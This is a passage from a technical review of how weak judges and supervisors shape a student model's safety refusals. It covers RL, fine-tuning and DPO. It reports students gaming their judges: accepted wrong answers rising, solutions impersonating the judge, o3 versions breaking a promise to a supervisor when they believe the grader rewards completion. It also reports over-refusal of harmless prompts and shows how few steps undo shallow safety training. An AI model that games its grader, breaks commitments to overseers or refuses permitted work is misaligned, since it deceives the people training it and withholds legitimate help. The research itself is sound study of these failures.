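Safety experiments therefore show directly that a student can learn to refuse and then comply, and that refusing harmless requests can earn high scores. Researchers can see more clearly in mathematics how much the damage depends on the judge's ability, because they can check each answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a student with half a billion parameters on school math problems, without a drift penalty. The judges saw the student's solutions but not the correct answers.

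| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Student's accuracy at the start | Student's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

All three judges stayed fixed, so the rise in accepted errors came entirely from changes in the student's answers. The better judges were fooled less, though even the best accepted about three times as many wrong answers as before. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly improve this student either, so the judge didn't cause the flat accuracy in the last row, but the judges in the other two rows probably did cause the falls in accuracy there.

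Students may also learn to work out what the grader wants, which is more general than learning a particular judge's weaknesses. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

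In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then complete a coding task that was hard to finish without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, where later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

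Nobody has run this test on refusals. If the tendency carries over, a student could guess that a safety judge rewards apologies without having to discover it by trial and error. It might also refuse less reliably when it believes that no judge is reading.

### Can training limit the effect?

To keep a student from exploiting its judge, developers usually add a drift penalty. The formula shows that a larger $\beta$ helps by shrinking the effect of every scoring error, but it also shrinks the effect of every correct score. Lee and colleagues tried a penalty ten times as strong, with half the learning rate, in two Llama runs. Harmful answers fell only to 5.9%, compared with 3.0% and 4.0% in the main runs, and harmful answers that Jev confidently passed were no rarer overall. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a drift penalty did not stop students from exploiting the judges that didn't reason.

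Aouad and colleagues give a rule for how much drift to allow. In their model, the best possible gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted drift. Drift much beyond $\log M$ brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of drift. Because they assume that labels are at worst noisy, their rule gives no safe amount of drift for a judge with a consistent bias.

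Stopping training early works if someone can tell when to stop. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard math problems with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the student's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. As with weak labels, one could find the peak only by using the correct answers. Safety training may not have a single peak. In one of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, the success rate of HarmBench attacks was 3% after 100 steps, 1% after 200 and 15% after 300.

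Replacing the judge helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. A newer version of Jev confidently missed 29 harmful answers, compared with 30 for the old version. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each caught only one of ten answers that people had labeled harmful and Jev had confidently passed, although the annotators had disagreed about these answers.

A more active defense is to train a second model, called an auditor, to detect answers that exploit the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one model searches for flaws in a fixed reward model, and the auditor learns to recognize the resulting answers from the reward model's internal activations. During the student's training, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious answers. An auditor trained on one kind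 of exploit also helped suppress others.

Kenton and colleagues instead had the student argue against its own solutions in front of the judge. Accuracy peaked about two points higher, closing 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and stayed near that peak. The critic needed a strict word limit because it otherwise learned to win by writing at length.

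## What does a student learn by imitating weak refusals?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers, including their mistakes. It can't search for answers that fool a judge, as it can in reinforcement learning. The kinds of mistakes it copies depend on whether the weak supervisor wrote the answers or only selected them.

### Written answers and selected answers

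When a weak supervisor selects answers from a more capable model instead of writing them, its own factual errors and stock phrases stay out of the training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used roughly this method to prepare answers for pretrained models such as Llama 3 8B. The instruction-tuned version of the same model wrote safe answers to harmful prompts, explaining the harm and redirecting the user in more varied words than a standard refusal. The researchers only had to remove broken answers and audit a sample from each category of harm, which a weak supervisor might also manage.

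Selection makes errors of a different kind. Let $h$ be the share of harmful answers before selection, $m$ the supervisor's rate of missed harm and $f$ its rate of false alarms. The harmful share of the answers it keeps is

$$\frac{h\,m}{h\,m + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

With $h = 0.3$, $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, selection cuts the harmful share from 30% to 8.7%. If the student learns that mixture and the supervisor selects again from the student's new answers, making fresh random errors, the share falls to about 2%. A second round doesn't help if the supervisor always catches plain compliance and always passes disclaimed compliance, which makes up a fifth of the harmful answers. The first round still cuts the harmful share to 8.7%, but the remaining harmful answers are all disclaimed compliance, and the second round raises the share to 9.6%. If false alarms fall mostly on safe completions, the student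 sees few safe completions and learns to refuse curtly.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a weak supervisor should refuse 100 harmful requests but gets 15% of them wrong at random. A classifier trained on its labels learns that "refuse" has a probability of 0.85 for each request. It outputs the more likely label, so it is right all 100 times. A model trained to write answers like the supervisor's learns the same probabilities but samples from them, so it complies with about 15 of the requests.

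Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model that perfectly fits the answers of several sources reproduces their average, which can't beat the best source. Their proof assumes unlimited data and sources that are equally likely to answer any question.

Lowering the temperature changes the result. At temperature $\tau$, a model that gives option $y$ the probability $p(y)$ chooses it with probability

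$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

If refusing and complying were each a single token, the writer's 15% error rate would fall to 3% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.1% at 0.25. At a temperature of 2 it would rise to 30%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would remove the errors, as the classifier does. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in chess. Their models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less diversity in its data.

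Temperature also affects real refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* compared greedy answers with answers sampled at a temperature of 2 for seven open models. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

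Low temperature works on individual tokens, though, not whole answers. Suppose the 85% of answers that are good open in eight equally common ways, each with a probability of about 10.6%, while the 15% that are bad all open with "Sure". Greedy decoding then picks "Sure" every time. This is unlikely in practice because refusals tend to share a few openings, but a trainer who varies the wording of refusals should check for it.

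### Systematic mistakes

None of this helps when the supervisor makes the same mistake every time. If it always gives disclaimed compliance to questions about stealing cars, a classifier and a writer both learn the wrong response. Low temperature can even make things worse. If the supervisor is wrong 60% of the time on one kind of request, the writer is wrong 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and always wrong under greedy decoding. The student can then do better only by drawing on its earlier training, as strong classifiers sometimes do when they predict a different label from the weak one.

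In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated experts with independent false beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The gain under greedy decoding depends on the experts' errors being independent. Real non-experts often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a majority vote can't remove those. Learning a refusal policy from one weak supervisor is even harder, because there are no other experts to outvote the supervisor.

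*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on sets of 3,000 examples, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. Even at 10%, the model gave notably more harmful answers, and the problem grew as the share of harmful examples rose. The researchers warn that a developer who checks only helpfulness could miss this change.

### Correct refusals that teach over-refusal

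Kim and Kim's training experiments show how a supervisor that correctly refuses every harmful request can still teach the student to refuse harmless ones. The researchers split refusals into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason, then varied where the statement appeared, whether each part was present, and whether the reason named the requested action. Llama 3.3 70B edited the answers, changing as little else as possible.

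Kim and Kim fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been trained as assistants. Each training set combined 1,024 ordinary instructions with 256 harmful requests and their refusals. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the Llama student answered. The prompts in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are harmful, while those in XSTest and OKTest only sound harmful.

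| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest (safe prompts) | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 3 | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Reason, then statement | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason only, naming the action | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |

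Removing the opening statement and training on the reason alone raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the student answered from 39% to 71%. A reason that named the action raised it to 80%. Safety fell slightly, more clearly for Mistral, whose compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 6% with the reason alone and to 8% when the reason named the action. On four tests with adversarial prompts, students trained on the reason alone were about as safe as those trained on both, and students trained on the statement alone were less safe.

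The wording of the refusal is only part of the cause. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the Llama student answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, almost as few as with a real refusal statement. Rotating through 15 different refusal statements raised the figure to 55%. A fixed opening seems to be easy for the student to associate with alarming words. In a manual check of 79 safe prompts, the first token depended mainly on a risky-sounding word in 48 cases for the student trained on refusal statements and reasons, and in none for the student trained on reasons alone.

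Another experiment added the statement only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the answer rate on harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 88% to 72%, while it stayed at 88% or 90% with every other version of the training data. The result for "money" is less convincing because the answer rate fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was attached to "money", but also fell to 42% when it was attached to any of the other words.

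All the refusals in these experiments were appropriate, so the results don't show what happens when a supervisor also makes mistakes. They suggest that a supervisor's style matters even when its decisions are right. GPT-4o would be a poor model to copy because it apologizes and refuses without explaining why. A student that gives only reasons may leave users unsure whether it has declined, so stating the refusal after the reasons could be a reasonable compromise.

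### The first few tokens

Openings also matter because safety training acts mostly on them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the whole product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. The model then remains as willing as before to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one.

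Qi and colleagues took base models without safety training, began their answers with a short refusal phrase, and let the models continue. For Llama 2 7B, this cut harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, so the base model could already finish a refusal. They also compared the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models on harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. When a harmful answer was already under way, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

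The training data explain part of this. People don't write examples that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at recovering from one. Qi and colleagues therefore made such examples artificially. They took 256 harmful requests and, half of the time, placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The student had to minimize

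$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Only the refusal counts toward the loss, so the student learns to stop the harmful text without learning to write it. After this training, Llama 2's chat model continued harmful openings in 3% to 5% of cases, down from 42% to 57%, and lost little general helpfulness.

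Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. A penalty on changes to the first five tokens kept the rate below 5% after full fine-tuning on the same examples. The penalty could protect an already safe student from a weak supervisor's harmful answers, but it would also limit useful corrections to how the student begins its answers.

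Later work has explained the effect further and found ways to reduce it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the effect to how predictable a refusal becomes once it has started. The training signal from a token shrinks as its probability $p$ rises, roughly in proportion to $1-p$, so the model learns little from a token it already expects. Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the models they measured, the average probability rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, so the signal should weaken without disappearing. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the effect to weak signals at later positions and proposes extra training there.

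Changing the order of training can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preference pairs in stages and suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard training, with nearly as large a gain between tokens 20 and 100. Models may also recognize harm late in an answer even as they continue writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of this recognition grow stronger as a harmful answer continues, but show up clearly only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

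### Answers that refuse and then comply

Disclaimed compliance begins like a real refusal, so training that acts on openings can't distinguish the two. Suppose a supervisor's answers to harmful requests are 85% refusals and 15% disclaimed compliance, and all of them start with "I'm sorry". The student learns to apologize every time. It learns the 85/15 split only where the answers diverge, perhaps at a word like "However". A search for refusal phrases would then count every answer as a refusal, although 15% are harmful.

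If Lyu and colleagues are right about where the training signal is strong, a student should easily learn to shift from apology to instructions, because that shift is the least predictable point in the answer. None of these studies trained a student on such data, so this is a prediction. But they do show that an answer can open with a refusal and still be harmful. Some of the base models' answers did this, and Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage after a long, proper refusal could make the answer harmful.

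Qi and colleagues' recovery examples cover only answers that are harmful from the start. Lyu and colleagues place harmful passages at random points inside refusals, choose the passage the model is most likely to continue, and train the model to return to refusing. This training is closer to what disclaimed compliance requires, but it needs a correct refusal to return to, which a weak supervisor may not be able to identify.

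### Letting the strong model rewrite the answers

*A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the student use weak answers as hints about what its trainer wants, instead of imitating them directly. The paper treats the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas. The weak model has the right concept but carries it out badly. In the paper's running example, a small model, Falcon 7B, has to answer as a pirate. Its answer sounds like a pirate's but wrongly names John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in a film that starred Paul Newman.

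Fine-tuning on such answers teaches the accent and the errors together. A trainer can hold the student closer to its original state, but then it learns less of the accent. In a simplified model based on linear regression, Somerstep and colleagues show that the student's expected error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_s^2$$

where $b_w$ is the weak model's bias, $b_s$ is the strong model's bias before training, and $\eta$ is the strength of the pull toward the original model. (The full bound has a third term, which is never negative.) If both biases equal 1, no choice of $\eta$ brings the error below one half.

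Their alternative, called refinement, has three steps:

1. Put some of the weak model's questions and answers into the strong model's prompt as examples.
2. Ask the strong model a new question, which it answers in the style of the examples but from its own knowledge.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on many of these new answers.

In the film example, the refined answer kept the pirate accent and named Paul Newman. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, though more slowly when the weak model is worse.

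The researchers tested refinement on the pirate persona, on math problems and on explaining science through analogies. Four small models supplied the weak answers, except in math, where three did. The students were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored the persona answers from 1 to 10 for content and style. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on a set of factual questions, with Llama 2 7B as the weak model.

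| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Training through an intermediate model | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Mixing weak answers with the student's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

With Falcon as the weak model, refinement kept the content score high, at 7.58, but the style score fell to 5.70. In math, direct training on weak answers often made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse than it was without training, while refined answers improved it. GPT-4o mini gained little from either.

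None of the tasks involved refusing. One assumption is that the strong model is already capable of the desired behavior, which is plausible for a model that has seen many refusals. Another is that the weak model's mistakes don't resemble a different concept, which looks doubtful for refusals. A pirate who gets a film wrong is still clearly a pirate, but a supervisor that refuses harmless questions by mistake looks just like one whose policy is to refuse anything alarming. The strong model could infer that policy from the examples and apply it more consistently than the supervisor did.

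In a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, some of the same researchers (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) are less optimistic about refinement. They show that in a more general setting, both direct training and refinement leave some error that more data can't remove. In refinement, the strong model keeps giving some weight to the wrong concepts. In a new pirate-style test, refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly.

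They compared it with an idealized method that uses the weak answers only to select among the strong model's own answers. The method sorts the strong model's answers into clusters and trains the student only on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy. The researchers caution that the method may be impractical for real tasks, and their test was easy because the model started with one desirable and one undesirable persona. Refusals would be harder to sort, because the cluster nearest to a supervisor's refusals could also contain answers that apologize in the same words and then comply.

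## What does a student learn from pairs ranked by a weak judge?

Ranking two answers is easier than writing a good one, so a supervisor that writes poor refusals may still produce useful pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). A weak judge will put some pairs in the wrong order, but DPO can make a student less safe even when the order is right. It trains the student to widen the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected answers, and that gap can grow while both answers become less likely.

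### Building a safety pair

Razin and colleagues built their pairs in a common way, starting from the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench:

1. The student writes two answers to each request.
2. A judge model labels each answer as a refusal or not.
3. If the labels differ, the refusal becomes the preferred answer. If they match, PairRM, a small reward model, breaks the tie.
4. The student trains on the pairs with DPO.

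What a pair can teach depends on the two answers in it.

| The two answers | What a correct ranking teaches | How a weak judge can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal, full compliance | To refuse this request | It rarely does |
| Hard refusal, disclaimed compliance | To refuse this request | It takes the apology for a refusal and sees a tie |
| Safe completion, hard refusal | To help where that is safe | It reacts to the topic and prefers the refusal |
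| Two hard refusals | Only a preference in wording | It ranks them by style |
| Two harmful answers | Which one is less bad, though the student should give neither | It misses the harm in one and prefers it |

A trainer can drop ties instead of breaking them. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful answers, flags 10% of safe ones, and makes these mistakes independently. Given one safe and one harmful answer, it ranks them correctly 72% of the time, ties them 26% of the time, and reverses them 2% of the time. But given two safe answers, it wrongly ranks one above the other 18% of the time.

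Such mistakes add up when most pairs contain two safe answers. If 100 pairs include 70 with two safe answers, 25 with one safe and one harmful answer, and 5 with two harmful answers, the judge keeps about 33 pairs. Only 18 of those correctly rank a safe answer above a harmful one, and about 13 rank one safe answer above another because of a false alarm. Random false alarms would largely cancel out over many pairs, but if the judge flags safe completions more often than curt refusals, these pairs teach the student to refuse curtly.

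Some methods use safety labels to correct the ranking. SafeDPO, a baseline in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), discards pairs with two unsafe answers and reverses any pair that ranks an unsafe answer above a safe one. But if the judge labels harmful answers as safe when they include a disclaimer, SafeDPO would not correct pairs that rank those answers above refusals.

### Likelihood displacement

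Suppose the preferred answer has a log probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. After training, their log probabilities are −30 and −50. The gap has grown from 2 to 20, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It does little damage if the probability moves to similar answers, but a great deal if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

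They first showed this in a simple setting where a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", shifted probability toward "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

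The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It compares its internal state with a vector for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. During training on one pair of single-token answers, the log probability of any other token $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = a\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle + c$$

where $W_z$ is the vector for token $z$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected tokens, $a$ is positive, and $c$ is the same for every such $z$. What the preferred and rejected tokens have in common cancels out in the subtraction.

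A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can favor "Yes". In this example, "Never" is at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so training pushes the model's state by +0.5. Each answer's score changes by its position times this push: −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises.

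For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that predicts the effect. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions in the preferred answer, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means more similar answers and a larger expected fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 general chat pairs that differed in score. Ranking the groups by score exactly matched ranking them by how much that probability fell, whereas the number of edits separating the two answers predicted almost none of the fall. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so they corrected it for length before using it on refusals.

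### Training on refusals that lowers the refusal rate

The refusal experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT. These models already refused most harmful requests, so for over 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. DPO reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain these drops.

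A better judge would probably not have prevented this. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so it hardly mattered which of two refusals the student learned to prefer. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals tended to have the highest CHES scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rate fell again. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

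This is encouraging for weak supervision, because the most useful pairs were mostly a refusal and a compliant answer, which even a weak judge can often rank. But filtering by similarity might also remove pairs that teach finer distinctions, such as preferring a refusal with useful advice to one without. The experiment measured only whether the models refused, not the quality of the remaining refusals.

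Later work confirms that preferred answers can become less likely in safety training, but the outcome was different. Cherednichenko and Klypa taught base models from eight families to follow instructions, then trained them on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. In a run with Gemma 2, DPO and SafeDPO clearly reduced the probability of the preferred answers. Yet across the models, both methods were among the best at preventing harmful answers, but they also increased over-refusal and worsened answers to ordinary requests. The difference may be due to the pairs, which came from an existing dataset instead of a student that mostly refused already.

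Their own method, Suan, adds a penalty for moving the probability of either answer away from its starting value:

$$\beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the answers' probabilities haven't changed and grows as they rise or fall, so the student can't easily widen the gap between two answers by making both less likely. Suan came close to DPO's safety with less over-refusal.

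Other fixes have mostly been tested on different tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards whatever a model could learn from similar pairs. They make small random changes to the model, check which ones make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the successful changes into an update. They tested this method on general chat. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss and tests it on summaries of Reddit posts. Neither result shows how these methods would affect refusals.

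### Replacing the verdict with rules

A judge's ranking gives a trainer little to check. Lyu and Rahmani's Symbolic Preference Labeling, described in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), splits the judgment into recorded steps. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first fills in ten attributes. Six describe the request: its topic, whether its framing is educational, historical or fictional, and whether it asks for a specific method or for ordered steps. The other four record whether the answer refuses, gives substantive information, includes caveats, or points to resources such as a crisis line.

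Eight fixed rules then turn the attributes into one of five ranked verdicts.

| Request | Answer | Verdict | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Substantive | Helpful compliance | 4 |
| Sensitive topic with a framing, no method or steps | Substantive | Helpful compliance | 4 |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Refusal | Justified refusal | 3 |
| Self-harm, unless framed and without a method or steps | Refusal with resources | Justified refusal | 3 |
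| Any | Neither a refusal nor substantive | Partial compliance | 2 |
| Harmless topic | Refusal | Unjustified refusal | 1 |
| Sensitive topic with a framing, no method or steps | Refusal | Unjustified refusal | 1 |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Substantive | Harmful compliance | 0 |

"Partial compliance" has the unusual meaning here of an answer that neither refuses nor offers anything useful. The answer with the higher verdict becomes the preferred one. Two answers produce no pair if their verdicts tie or if no rule covers one of them. For example, no rule covers a model's answer to a plain question that concerns a sensitive topic but has no framing and asks for no method.

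Lyu and Rahmani kept 465 of 481 pairs. In 373 of these, a helpful answer ranked above an unjustified refusal, and in 90 a justified refusal ranked above a harmful answer. They trained Gemma 4 12B on the pairs with DPO, using five random seeds. On average, the trained models refused 40.82% of 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts. These rates alone don't show whether the labels helped. They also come from searching the first 400 characters of each response for refusal phrases, which can miss compliance that comes with a disclaimer.

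The researchers also prompted the same Llama model to judge the pairs, using the rules written in plain English. The judge agreed with the rule-based labels on 350 of the 443 pairs it could rank and reversed the other 93. Students trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.47% of the harmless prompts, while those trained on the judge's labels refused 45.58%. They refused toxic prompts at about the same rate, 85.01% and 84.76% respectively. The comparison may favor the rules because the rule-based method selected the pairs. There are also no human labels to show whether the rules or the judge ranked the 93 reversed pairs correctly.

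A label can be wrong even though anyone can recompute it from the stored attributes and a solver confirmed that the rules never give one answer two different verdicts. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and Llama's labels often differed from theirs on whether a prompt asked for steps. Llama marked 43 prompts as asking for steps when they did not, and made no errors in the other direction. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can cause the rules to label a helpful answer "harmful compliance" and an unnecessary refusal "justified". These errors all favor over-refusal, and the rules carry them into the labels consistently. Llama also failed to label eight of the 22 harmful self-harm prompts because it responded with a refusal or an offer of support instead.

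Even perfect attributes would leave out important distinctions. The rules check whether an answer has substance but not whether that substance is dangerous. If the car-theft question counts as a request for a method, the safe completion about signal-blocking pouches is therefore classed as "harmful compliance", just like instructions for stealing the car.

None of the rules uses the caveats attribute, so adding a warning to theft instructions can't by itself improve their verdict. But the model that fills in the attributes may wrongly label a long apology as a refusal, and the answer would then count as justified under the rules. Nobody has checked the four answer attributes against human labels, so it is unknown how often this happens.

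### Whose refusals should the student prefer?

A trainer can avoid pairs of similar answers by taking the preferred answer from elsewhere, such as a person or a stronger model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Index SLM Technical Report* for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In one version of the safety data, the preferred answer was a refusal written by a person. In the other, the model wrote the refusal itself, using a system prompt with an instruction to refuse. Both versions used the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one.

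The human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned, while its own refusals avoided both problems. The developers attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

Human refusals had high perplexity for this model, so learning to prefer them changed the model more. The report gives no refusal rates, and its example suggests another explanation. In that example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human refusal apologizes and invites another question, while the model's own refusal explains the damage viruses do and suggests ways to protect a computer. Kim and Kim found that training on reasons causes less over-refusal than training on stock apologies, so the content of the refusals may have mattered as much as their source.

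Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide much more data in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied where the answers came from. For three of these models, the table shows the percentage of answers to 100 adversarial requests that received GPT-4o's highest harmfulness score.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
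|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own best and worst answers | 16 | 3 | 29 |
| Best and worst answers from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the student's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset over the student's own | 64 | 56 | 68 |

In the first two rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The student's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, though some differences were only two or three prompts. The source of the pairs hardly affected scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

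Wang and colleagues think the students learned a shortcut. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the students' own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few training steps. A student could therefore learn to recognize which model wrote an answer without learning what made it safe. Across the datasets, the safest students came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Matching the answers' average length, removing formatting marks and matching their relevance to the prompt didn't solve the problem, so the exact shortcut remains unknown.

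Wrong rankings may also have contributed. A reward model compared the answers in the first two rows, but in the last two, the borrowed answer was always ranked higher, even if the student's own answer was safer. The fairest comparison is therefore between the first two rows, where the student's own answers have a smaller advantage. The study also didn't measure over-refusal.

These findings seem to conflict with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where training on the student's own answers caused displacement but training on human-labeled answers from a variety of other models did not. The explanation is probably how the two answers in a pair differ. Two refusals from one student differ too little, while an answer from GPT-4o and one from a small model differ in ways unrelated to safety. The second Index method avoids both problems when the student's ordinary answer complies,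 because the same model writes a refusal and a compliant answer in much the same style. If the ordinary answer is already a refusal, the pair again contains two refusals, and a trainer should probably drop it.

### Correcting for reversed pairs

Some variants of DPO are designed for data in which a share of the pairs is in the wrong order. Robust DPO, or rDPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumes that each ranking has the same known chance $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being reversed. Write $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair in the order the judge gave, and $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss in the opposite order. The new loss is

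$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let $A$ be the ordinary loss for the true order and $B$ the loss for the reverse. The judge gives the true order with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reverse with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average of the numerator is

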